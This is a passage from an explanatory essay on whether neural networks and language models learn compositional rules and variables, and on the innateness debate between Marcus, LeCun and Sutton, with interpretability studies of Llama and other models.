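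Comparing these networks to people was also problematic. An adult who hears "dax" used as a verb already knows how thousands of other verbs behave. A network trained from scratch on SCAN has been trained on only three or four verbs, which gives it no basis for generalizing their behavior to a new one.

### Practice at combining words

In 2023 Lake and Baroni gave a standard transformer the missing experience by changing only its training. They called the method meta-learning for compositionality and described it in their *Nature* paper, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*.

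Each training exercise used a different small language. The network received some words and phrases with their meanings, followed by a new phrase to interpret. In one language, "dax" might mean a red circle and "dax fep" three red circles. If "zup" means a yellow circle, "zup fep" should mean three yellow circles. The words had different meanings in the next exercise, so the network could not rely on memorising them and had to work them out from the examples and combine them. Back-propagation adjusted the weights after the exercises. After about 100,000 languages, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on new languages.

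Lake and Baroni gave 25 adults a similar task. The adults answered about 80% of the questions correctly, and the network did about as well. It also made some of the same mistakes, such as translating each word separately and in order. But the researchers had deliberately included such mistakes in the training answers, so the shared mistakes are weaker evidence than the accuracy. With a version of the method adapted to SCAN, the network got less than 1% of the new-verb commands wrong. It still failed on longer sequences, which its training had not prepared it for.

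Lake and Baroni presented this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, because a network with no added symbolic parts had become systematic. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, a 2025 position paper by Moritz Willig, Kristian Kersting and others, disputes that. It argues that such networks succeed, if at all, only under a narrow definition of the meta-learning task. The failure on longer sequences supports this argument, because someone who understands "and" can join two long commands without having practised commands of that length.

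A follower of Marcus could also repeat the objection to Seidenberg and Elman's model, since a program with explicit grammar rules wrote the exercises. The objection is less convincing here because the network handled new languages without the program after training, and children also learn from people who already know the grammar. The 2023 result is strong evidence against the claim that standard networks cannot learn to combine words systematically. But it doesn't show that they will do so without suitable practice, or that what they learn will hold for every case.

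### More data and larger models

Lake and Baroni designed their exercises to teach composition, whereas developers of LLMs mostly rely on large amounts of text. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025), Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug tested whether larger networks and more data could be enough. They trained standard networks on artificial tasks built from reusable parts, and found that larger networks trained on more data learned to handle combinations they had never seen. They also proved that the number of units a network needs can grow in proportion to the number of parts, even though the number of possible combinations grows far faster.

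The training examples must cover the range of tasks well enough for the network to generalize. If a part of a task is missing, or appears in too few combinations, more examples of everything else may not help. Redhardt and colleagues also linked weak internal separation of a task's parts to image generators' failures to combine familiar concepts.

This fits a distinction Marcus drew in 1998. An input lies inside the "training space" if all its features appeared in training, even if the combination is new, and outside it if any feature is new. Marcus accepted that networks can often generalise inside this space. Scaling improves this generalisation and also enlarges the space.

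LLMs extend the range of new items a network can handle, using an approach that Marcus did not expect to work. Critics of his 1998 argument had suggested encoding items by their features, so that nothing would be entirely new. Marcus replied that realistic new items would often have untrained features. But an LLM breaks an unfamiliar word such as "blicket" into smaller pieces of text that appeared many times in its training data, and it can then use the word in a sentence. A user would have to try quite hard to type something made of pieces that were absent from that data. Researchers have also found components in LLMs that help complete ABA and ABB patterns with arbitrary words.

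LLMs are harder to test because their training data is so large. Lake and Baroni knew every command in their training data, so they could be certain that "jump twice" was new to their networks. Hardly anyone outside the company that trained an LLM can check trillions of tokens for a particular example or something close to it. A correct answer from an LLM is therefore weaker evidence of a general rule than a correct answer from a small network trained from scratch. But the small networks' failures are also weak evidence about a model trained on millions of sentences with new verbs in them.

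Long multiplication can help test whether a model has learned a rule, because no model could have memorised the products of all large numbers. The digits are familiar, and the rule is the same for numbers of any length. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. They argued that the models were matching parts of problems they had seen instead of learning the full procedure. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures don't describe current models, and any model that can run code can calculate the exact answer. But reasoning models later showed a similar drop in accuracy on longer versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

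*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), by Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues, studied small transformers to find the cause. Multiplying two four-digit numbers requires 16 products of single digits, and the middle digits of the answer depend on many of these products and on the amounts carried from earlier columns. Transformers trained only on questions and answers got fewer than 1% of new problems right, and increasing the number of layers from two to 12 didn't help. When the researchers first trained a transformer with the intermediate steps written out, then gradually removed them, it reached 100% accuracy without writing out any steps. A two-layer transformer trained to keep track of running totals as well as produce the answer reached 99%.

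As in the 1998 copying test, the network could represent the procedure but did not learn it when trained on examples of the answer. Marcus thought the remedy was a built-in mechanism for handling variables. Bai and colleagues mostly solved the problem with a better training signal, but they had to know the procedure to design that signal, and they tested it only on numbers of a fixed length.

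## Do language models contain variables and rules?

On simple tasks, many language models contain something close to variables and rules. Since 2023, researchers have found internal vectors that work like placeholders. Editing these vectors changes a model's answers much as changing a variable changes a program's output. But the placeholders are messier than a program's variables, and most of the evidence comes from short artificial puzzles.

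### How to test for a variable

A right answer doesn't show whether a network used a rule, since it could also have reached the answer through statistical associations. Finding the relevant information inside the network doesn't show this either, because the network's activations (the values its units take for a given input) might reveal which word is the subject of a sentence even if the later layers don't use that information.

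To test whether a model's activations stand for a variable, researchers use a technique called patching. They run the model on one prompt, record some of its activations, and paste them into the same places while the model processes another prompt. Beforehand, they predict what the model will answer if those activations stand for a variable, and what it will answer if the activations only record a particular word. Then they check which prediction matches the model's answer.

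Many of these experiments target attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. The transformer keeps a vector for each token and updates it in every layer. A head compares the vector at one position with those at earlier positions and copies information from the ones that match best.

### One pattern, three kinds of head

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads each. They tested it on the ABA and ABB patterns from the infant experiments, replacing the syllables with random fragments of text. One prompt gave "iac ilege iac", "ptest yi ptest" and the unfinished "ks ixe", so the next fragment should be "ks". After two complete examples, the model got 95% of such problems right. Because the fragments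 were random, the model could not have relied on knowing which ones usually go together.

The researchers traced the answer through three stages:

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the last fragment of each complete example with the fragments before it. The second "iac" matches the fragment in first place. The heads pass on the place of the match and largely leave out "iac" itself. "Ptest" also matches the fragment in first place, so both endings get the same label, A.
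2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads work at the end of the prompt. They draw on the endings of the two complete examples, find A both times, and predict that A comes next. The model now has a variable for its answer but no fragment yet.
3. In the late layers, retrieval heads find the fragment that has the role of A in the unfinished example. This is "ks", which they copy to the output.

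To test the first stage, Yang and colleagues rearranged the same fragments into a second prompt with an ABB pattern: "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest", "ixe ks". The right answer is still "ks", and the complete examples still end in "iac" and "ptest", so only the pattern differs. They then copied the heads' activations at those endings into the ABA prompt. This should change nothing if the heads recorded fragments, but if they recorded variables, the model should treat the ABA prompt as ABB and favour "ixe". The patch did push the model towards "ixe".

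They also found that switching off the heads with the strongest effects soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When they started with those with the weakest effects, they had to switch off almost every head in the model to get the same result.

Of the 13 models they tested, the nine from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families had all three kinds of head. The four versions of GPT-2, an older model, did poorly on the task and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. The same three stages appeared in letter puzzles and in analogies based on synonyms and antonyms, but the heads that mattered for verbal analogies mostly differed from those that mattered for ABA patterns. These models seem to have several specialised mechanisms of the same general kind, whereas a programming language has one way of handling variables for every program.

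### Keeping track of who lives where

An ABA pattern needs only two variables. In ordinary text, a model has to track which facts go with which people. This is the binding problem that Smolensky tackled with tensor products.

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) told LLaMA 30B, an earlier Meta model, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city each lives in. They found that the model adds one vector, which they call a binding ID, to its vectors for Alice and France, and a different one to its vectors for Bob and Thailand. To answer a question about Bob, it finds the country with the matching ID. Addition is enough to record who goes with which country because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. Adding all four words into a single vector would lose the pairing.

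If this account is right, swapping the IDs on the two countries should make the model place Alice in Bangkok. That swap cut accuracy on the original facts from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the IDs on the two names did the same. Swapping both, which makes the pairs match again, brought accuracy back to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

The IDs are also fairly independent of content, as variables should be. When Feng and Steinhardt took IDs from a task about coloured shapes and used them for three people and three countries, the model got 71% right, against 33% for guessing and 88% with the task's own IDs. The interventions worked better in larger models. But the model used a different method on one question-answering task. It also confused people whose IDs were too similar. A computer doesn't have this problem, because it treats two memory addresses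 as either the same or different.

Longer lists cause similar trouble. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models lists of statements like "Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie. Earlier research suggested that a model finds the position of "pie" in the list and takes the name from that position. With 20 statements, this method worked well only near the start and end of the list. In the middle, the position signal spread to neighbouring statements, and in one small model the method accounted for only about 20% of the answers.

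The models compensated for this with two other methods, one based on the word in the question and the other on a direct pointer to the answer. A formula combining all three methods predicted the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement. So the models do bind, but through a mix of methods rather than a single reliable one. Unlike a program, which looks up the tenth item as reliably as the first, a model that binds correctly in a short text may fail in a long one.

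### Learning to follow a chain

Most researchers get LLMs only after they are fully trained, so Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer to find out how variable binding develops. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, they used 450,000 toy programs of 17 lines each. A program might include b = 8, q = b and z = q among irrelevant lines, and the network would have to give the value of z. It had to follow up to four steps to reach a number.

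At first the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and got about 12% right. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% because it had learned to give the number in the first or second line. This often worked, since the programs tended to put the start of a long chain near the top. Much later it learned to trace the chain itself, and accuracy on new programs passed 99.9%. Patching showed the value moving along the chain from layer to layer. When the researchers replaced only the part of the activations that encoded numbers, the answer changed as predicted 92% of the time.

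However, when the answer was in the first line, the trained network still mostly used the shortcut of taking it from that line, and it used the general method for cases the shortcut couldn't handle. Someone who looked only at the score would assume that the network had learned one rule. The test programs also came from the same generator as the training programs, so the 99.9% score doesn't show how well the network would handle programs written in another style.

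### What makes a network learn symbols

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) tested which conditions produce these mechanisms by training small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. (Webb had also worked on the Llama study.) They gave each network one complete example and the first two tokens of another.

They averaged a network's activations at the end of the complete example over 1,000 ABA prompts, and did the same for ABB. The difference between the averages should be the network's code for the rule. They then took the activations for a new ABA prompt, subtracted the ABA average and added the ABB one. Their main measure, the flip rate, is the share of prompts for which the network then gives the answer the opposite rule requires. A high rate means the network relies on a code for the rule that works with any tokens.

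| What varied in training | Least varied data | Flip rate | Most varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Tokens with a fixed role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules (100 tokens) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The figures for the number of examples are weak evidence by themselves, because networks trained on 200 examples couldn't solve new problems at all. Li and Webb got more revealing results by making some tokens appear only as A in training and others only as B. Even when every token had a fixed role, the networks scored close to 100% on new problems of the same kind, but the flip rate was near zero. They had learned which tokens go where. When the researchers reversed the roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed. Critics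 have complained since 1998 that high test scores can be misleading in this way. Networks with a vocabulary of 10,000, however, also passed the reversed test.

Longer training also helped. With 50 or 100 tokens, the networks first found a statistical solution, and the flip rate rose sharply only when training continued well after they had solved the task. A much smaller network, with two layers instead of 12, went straight to a flip rate of 96%, presumably because it didn't have the capacity for the statistical solution.

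Li and Webb then removed features of the transformer that might help it handle symbols. Giving each position its own weights left the flip rate at 100%, as did using the same vectors for matching tokens and for copying their content. Changing how attention compares tokens lowered it to about 90%. A plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps to learn the task.

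This result is striking because multilayer perceptrons are the networks Marcus criticised in 2001. It weakens the argument that variables require built-in machinery, but it doesn't refute the 1998 proof. The proof concerns units that training never used, and the test prompts, though new, used tokens from the training vocabulary.

These networks did not reproduce the whole circuit from Llama. The transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but used a rotation instead of symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads. Their early layers stored the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate parts of a vector, one for A and one for B. Later layers rotated the vector according to the rule, so that the right token ended up in the part that determines the output. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads develop only with a greater variety of rules, but they haven't tested this. They also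 don't know how the perceptron does the task.

### How close to real symbols?

McCoy and colleagues tested more than repeated patterns. They edited the activations of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, while it worked on arithmetic, logic, code and English sentences. In one test, they gave it −2 + 3 × −4 and changed its internal 3 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. In another, they edited its representation of a sentence so that "polite" described the economists instead of the tourists. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the predicted answer 90% of the time.

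They also fitted their symbolic approximation to a model's vectors while leaving out certain combinations, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. The approximation still worked for those combinations on every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. It could work only if the model encodes "scientist" consistently across roles. Training now appears to produce this consistency often, even if, as Fodor and McLaughlin objected, nothing about networks requires it.

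McCoy and colleagues take the 10% of edits that failed as a sign that the model's symbols are only approximate, though some of those failures may instead reflect errors in the researchers' map of the model. Another of their results is stronger evidence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector that GPT-OSS produces at the full stop. Although it had trained only on the model's real vectors, the network scored 71% with those and 96% with cleaned-up symbolic versions. The model's encoding therefore seems to approximate a cleaner symbolic structure.

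Yang and colleagues also found traces of particular fragments in what should have been pure variables. But a classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB with one set of fragments was over 98% accurate with a completely different set, so some of the information about the pattern didn't depend on the fragments. They point out that people's reasoning also depends on its subject matter, and human symbols may be approximate too.

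It is still unclear why networks with such orderly encodings so often fail on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce orderly encodings only for combinations in the training data. That would fit the failures on SCAN, but it is a conjecture.

A bigger problem is that we can learn little about ordinary use from these results. The researchers chose short tasks with known symbolic solutions, and McCoy and colleagues had to guess in advance which roles to look for. All the models they examined were small and open enough for outsiders to inspect their internals. There is little evidence that such circuits govern an LLM's answer to an everyday question about a tenancy agreement or a rash. Even in the toy programs, the network often used a shortcut when a general method was available.

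### The critics' reply

Critics can reply, as they did long before these experiments, that such networks merely implement a symbol system. Yang and colleagues partly agree, since their results suggest that networks reason abstractly only by developing their own symbol processing. McCoy and colleagues don't consider this implementation, because the symbols are inexact. They prefer Smolensky's 1988 view that networks approximate symbol systems without fully implementing them. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, a position paper, argues that LLMs switch between near-discrete and graded processing as needed, and that this may be one of the main reasons they work so well.

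These experiments contradict the claim that networks won't learn variables from examples, and objecting that the networks merely implement symbol manipulation does not support that claim. A critic would do better to accept the findings and ask how reliable such variables are. The rule "for any x, output x x" clearly holds for every x, but nobody can yet say the same of a circuit inside an LLM, which may become less accurate in the middle of a long list or be overridden by a shortcut.

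## Does intelligence need built-in structure?

Every learner needs some built-in structure, but nobody has shown that AI needs the particular structures Marcus proposes. Structure that suits a task can greatly reduce the data a network needs. But with enough data and computing power, networks have learned several things that critics thought engineers would have to build in.

### Every learner has a prior

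The even numbers in Marcus's copying test fit both the rule "copy every digit" and the rule "copy every digit but the last, then write 0". A learner's prior, or inductive bias, is whatever makes it prefer one of these rules. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) cites the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that no learning method is best for every problem. Even a plain network has a prior, because its designers choose the number of layers and the rule for adjusting the weights.

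Marcus divides what a mind starts with into algorithms, formats for representing things, and knowledge. A blank slate would have only a minimal algorithm, such as a rule for adjusting weights, and would learn everything else from experience. Hardly anyone defends that extreme, so the dispute is over how much more structure a learner needs, what kind, and whether it should come from engineers or training data.

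### The proposed machinery

In 2017 Marcus listed ten things that AI might need from the start:

- representations of objects
- structured representations, like those of algebra
- operations over variables
- a distinction between kinds and individuals, such as cats and Felix
- ways to represent sets, places, paths, obstacles and individuals that last over time
- a way to represent what an object can be used for
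- the connectedness of things in space and time
- causality
- translational invariance, which means recognising a thing wherever it appears
- the ability to weigh costs against benefits

Some of the proposed built-in structures come from *The Algebraic Mind* and the rest from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who argues that infants have "core knowledge" of a few domains. Infants can track objects to some extent, for example, and Spelke doubts that anyone could acquire the idea of an object, a set or a place by association alone. She counts at least six core systems, including ones for objects, agents, number and navigation, but doesn't expect many more, because an infant with too many would struggle to choose among them.

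Marcus also cited the infant rule-learning experiments, which large replications have since failed to confirm, but the research on objects doesn't depend on them. As Marcus wrote, it is "an open empirical question" whether machines need the same built-in structure.

### The 2017 debate

Marcus presented the list at New York University on 5 October 2017, in a debate with Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer at NYU and Facebook. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness billed the event as AI's version of the nature-nurture debate. LeCun expected general learning mechanisms to play the most important role. Marcus thought AI would remain limited without much more innate machinery for particular domains. By Marcus's account, the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, asked about the ten items, and LeCun answered that none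 needed to be innate.

Yet LeCun's best-known invention, the convolutional network, builds in one of them. It applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so a network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. Marcus pointed out that LeCun had written in 1989 that networks generalise better with more built-in knowledge.

LeCun gave a fuller answer four months later, in a discussion with the Stanford computational linguist Christopher Manning. Abigail See (2018), who moderated it, reports that Manning called structure a "necessary good" and LeCun called it a "necessary evil". LeCun objected that any built-in assumption is wrong for some of the data, and claimed that a network without convolution would work just as well but take longer to train. LeCun also argued that the brain learns to detect edges without built-in convolution, and guessed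 that convolutional networks might be obsolete within ten years. Transformers, often trained on much more data, have since replaced convolutional networks in many image systems, which fits LeCun's view that data can make up for missing structure.

LeCun accepted convolution as a prior but saw it as a temporary aid. He also agreed with Marcus that deep learning was incomplete, writing in a 2018 tweet reproduced by The Next Web that it was "quite obvious to everyone that we are missing something" and that the interesting question was what. He still accepts specialised designs where they work. LeCun and Manyika (2026) note that the successful models of proteins are specialised, though they hope for more generic models in future.

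### AlphaZero and MuZero

The best evidence that intelligence can start from a blank slate seemed to come from board games. In 2017 Google DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, and then AlphaZero, which also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi. DeepMind said AlphaGo Zero learned "without human knowledge" and started "*tabula rasa*", or from a blank slate.

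Marcus disagreed, concluding that AlphaZero showed "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with". AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who is winning. A separate procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, uses the network's output to decide which sequences of moves and replies to explore. It passes the estimates from the end of each sequence back to the current position and picks a move. Training adjusts the network to predict what the search will find. DeepMind's programmers wrote the search themselves, and they also supplied the rules, the board layout and the convolutional layers.

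This was a fair description of AlphaZero. But Marcus also expected DeepMind to do worse if it removed the built-in knowledge, and he expected that a single system for board games and Atari video games would probably need more built-in machinery than DeepMind's separate systems for each.

DeepMind soon tested both expectations. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced most of the rules with a learned model. MuZero turns the position into a set of numbers, which need not describe the board, and predicts how a move would change them. It then predicts the best next moves and the likely winner from the new numbers.

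| Component | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Built in | Built in |
| Convolution | Built in | Built in |
| Result of a move, during search | Built in | Learned |
| Legal moves | Built in | Built in for the current position, learned for later ones |
| End of the game, during search | Built in | Learned |

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record for the average score across 57 Atari games. DeepMind trained it separately on each game, so it did not carry knowledge from one game to another as people can. Still, it played both board games and Atari games with less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero needed for board games alone. Marcus was therefore wrong about the rules, but MuZero still used tree search, his main example of built-in structure.

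Later work suggests that networks can learn some of that too. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) describes a network with no search procedure that learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get permanently stuck. The network benefited from extra thinking time, as a planner would, and beat networks whose designers had built in structure for planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds signs inside a Sokoban agent that it forms plans and changes them when they aren't feasible. It formed plans even in levels from which the researchers had removed the agent.

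The evidence from chess is weaker. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers that reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, without searching during play. But the transformers learned from 15 billion data points produced by Stockfish, a chess program that does search, and they still did not copy it perfectly.

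Another problem with using AlphaZero to argue for innate machinery is that tree search isn't among Marcus's ten items, and Marcus thinks people probably learn it. AlphaZero therefore supports the general claim that well-chosen structure helps, but provides little evidence about objects, causality or the rest of the list. Marcus also took AlphaZero as fresh evidence that people can't learn language without innate machinery for trees. That is a stretch, because a tree of possible chess moves has little in common with the grammatical structure of a sentence.

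### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known case against building in human knowledge. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers keep programming in what they know, which helps at first but then holds them back. As computing power gets cheaper, simpler methods that can use more of it win. In chess, a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton listed space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries among the things engineers should not build in. His list overlaps heavily with what Marcus and Spelke think minds start with.

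Sutton and Marcus both used Go as an example and drew opposite conclusions from it, partly because Sutton classifies search as a general method and Marcus classifies it as innate structure. Sutton, like Marcus, didn't want a blank slate, and recommended building in methods that can discover things. Their substantive disagreement is about whether to build in knowledge of what the world is like.

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) replied that Sutton's examples came from closed-ended problems, such as games and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended. No amount of practice at Go prepares a system for an emergency like the one on Apollo 13, where engineers had to improvise an air filter for the astronauts. Marcus also tested GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on a problem in which six frogs are on a log, two leave, and three more join. It answered seventeen. He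 argued that systems would stay unreliable unless they reasoned over detailed internal models of the world, and he doubted that larger training sets would be enough.

The distinction is sensible, but Marcus underestimated how far general methods would get with open-ended problems. LLMs now hold conversations and write software, although nobody has programmed a model of the world into them. They only partly support Sutton's view, though, because they learn human knowledge from text that people wrote. Sutton's company, Oak Lab, instead aims to build agents that learn from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. By 2025, the two agreed about the problems with LLMs, according to Marcus's *Game over for pure LLMs*, but Marcus still put more weight on innate constraints and Sutton on reinforcement learning.

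### Learning from as little as a child

The critics' strongest argument is how little language children need to learn to speak. By a common estimate, they hear fewer than 100 million words before their teens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much. Children may need so much less because they start with built-in structure.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because an LLM also learns law, programming and dozens of languages, and a child can see, touch things and talk to people. Marcus notes that blind children learn language and develop rich models of the world, so sight can't be the whole explanation. But the gap alone doesn't show how much of it is due to innate structure and how much to better experience.

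Researchers can test how much data language learning requires by training networks on about as many words as a child encounters. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition first held in 2023, entrants could use at most 100 million words. On the competition's tests, the winning networks beat some models trained on trillions of words. They did so with better general-purpose designs, without built-in grammar. Much of the data used to train LLMs is therefore unnecessary for basic competence in a language.

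In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; journal version 2025), McCoy and Griffiths tried to give a network a better starting point. They used a symbolic program that generates artificial languages and favours those with simple rules. One such language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. For each language, they trained a copy of a recurrent network on some strings and tested it on others. Then they adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn faster. After thousands of languages, the starting weights suited languages with simple rules.

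They then tried 56 new languages. An ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as a symbolic learner to do equally well, but the specially prepared network came close to the symbolic learner. The prepared network had a much smaller advantage over the ordinary one on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to children. Preparation lowered perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, only from 19.75 to 19.67. With a small network and one thirty-second of the text, it lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. Preparation helped most when data was scarce, although the effect also depended on the size of the network.

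Well and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning"*, object that good starting weights aren't a prior in the usual sense. A Bayesian prior keeps influencing what a learner prefers throughout training, whereas starting weights can be overwritten. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each language after at most 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, it got worse at predicting new strings.

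They also tested a language in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 a's, the network stopped at the right point for strings with up to 38 a's. Beyond that it stopped too early, whereas a symbolic learner that had found the rule would be right for any number. More examples did not fix this, since the network had handled up to 51 a's after training on only ten strings. Well and colleagues used only one of the 40 networks that McCoy and Griffiths had released, but their result matters more than the argument over the word "prior". The starting weights sped up learning but did not give the network a rule that holds for every length.

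### Which innateness claims survive

The claim that built-in structure reduces the data needed for learning still holds, and it matters most where mistakes do serious harm. Marcus gives the example of a baby ibex on a cliff, which could die if it had to learn to climb by falling. It might likewise be better for a robot to leave the factory already able to walk.

Li and Webb's networks learned something close to variables when their training data was varied enough, so engineers do not have to build variables in, at least for simple tasks. Game-playing systems did not need built-in rules to reach superhuman strength either.

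The case for the full list of ten remains weak. In 2018 Marcus knew of no systematic search for the innate knowledge that would help most across many kinds of tasks. He also admitted that the argument for adding such knowledge was weaker than the argument that AlphaZero already had some. LLMs have since shown that a system can do a great deal without hand-built versions of most items on the list. A critic can still argue that building them in would make AI more reliable, but supporting that claim requires a direct comparison between systems with and without them.

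## Do the ten limitations listed in 2018 still hold?

Three of the ten limitations still hold, one no longer does, and deep learning has partly overcome the other six. Marcus (2018) listed them in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, posted online on 2 January 2018. The transformer was then about half a year old, and OpenAI had not released its first GPT model.

Marcus offered the ten limitations as reasons to look beyond deep learning, so each claim should be judged as if it had been written today. Nine of the paper's ten headings contain the words "thus far", and read literally, those nine describe only the start of 2018, so later events could not refute them. Several claims are also hard to test because they are loosely worded. Marcus wrote that deep learning was not "sufficiently" transparent and had no "natural" way to handle hierarchy, without stating what would be sufficient or natural.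 For these claims, Marcus's examples are a better guide than the headings.

The ten points also overlap. Marcus traced several of them, including data hunger and poor transfer, to networks' failure to generalise far beyond their training examples. In the 2019 AI Podcast episode *Gary Marcus*, he declined to say which of the ten would matter most if solved, because they "go together a lot".

### Data hunger and transfer

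Marcus made up the word "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears that definition once can work out whether a friend has a schmister. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an idea from a verbal definition, and worked best with thousands or millions of examples.

The complaint about training data still holds, because training an LLM takes vastly more text than a child hears. But a trained LLM can pick up a new word from a definition, so the complaint about definitions no longer holds. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI told GPT-3 that to do a "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 produced one about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing "crazy farduddles".

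Transfer, Marcus's second point, means using what one has learned in a different situation. His main example was Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Admirers of DeepMind's Atari system reported that it had discovered how to tunnel through the wall and score from behind it. Marcus doubted that it understood what a tunnel or a wall was. Researchers at the company Vicarious had tested a newer network that played Breakout very well, and it failed when they moved the paddle up slightly.

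The other example came from Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added irrelevant sentences to reading tests. One passage described John Elway as the quarterback who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A network that had correctly answered "John Elway" then changed its answer to "Jeff Dean". Across 16 networks, such sentences cut the average score from 75% to 36%.

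GPT-3's handling of "farduddle" is an example of in-context learning, in which a model learns a new task from its prompt without any change to its weights. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), by Shivam Garg and colleagues, studied this ability in isolation, using small transformers. Each prompt gave inputs and outputs from a randomly chosen linear function, then one more input whose output the transformer had to predict. After training on many such functions, it did about as well on new ones as least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting a line. A network of 2018 would normally have needed retraining for each function.

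How well transformers generalize from examples in a prompt depends on what they were trained on. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained transformers on several families of functions, including straight lines and sine waves. The transformers could identify the family from a prompt and fit the function well. But they did badly on functions that combined a line with a sine wave, even though they could fit each separately. This is close to what Marcus would have predicted. LLMs are trained on a much wider range of data, so users less often give them tasks outside it.

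Games show the same split between broad and narrow training. One challenge Marcus proposed in 2018 was to build a system whose experience with one first-person shooter would help it in another that looked completely different. In November 2025 Google DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, an agent built on its Gemini model that can follow instructions in some games it never trained on. Yet agents trained on a single Atari game remain as fragile as the one from Vicarious's test. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Quentin Delfosse and colleagues made Atari games easier, and the agents' scores fell sharply while people adapted. Marcus's claim of "limited capacity for transfer" still holds for those agents, but it is now only partly true of deep learning in general.

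### Hierarchy and open-ended inference

The third limitation was that networks treat language as a flat list of features. Marcus gave the example of a sentence about a teenager's flying record, in which an embedded clause identifies the teenager. He thought networks had only inadequate substitutes for that structure, such as word position. Networks have since learned to encode sentence structure from text alone, but they can still fail on sequences longer than those they were trained on, so this limitation has been only partly overcome.

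Marcus then argued that a system couldn't infer who was leaving whom if it couldn't represent the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary". The best reading systems of the time did well on SQuAD, a test whose answers appear word for word in a short passage. They did far worse when they had to combine several sentences or use background knowledge. According to Marcus, no deep learning system could draw open-ended inferences with "anything like human-level accuracy".

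That same month, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba narrowly beat the human score for exact answers on SQuAD. Its creators responded with a version that included more than 50,000 unanswerable questions, and a system that had scored 86% on the old version scored 66% on the new one. By 2019 networks had passed the human score on the new version too.

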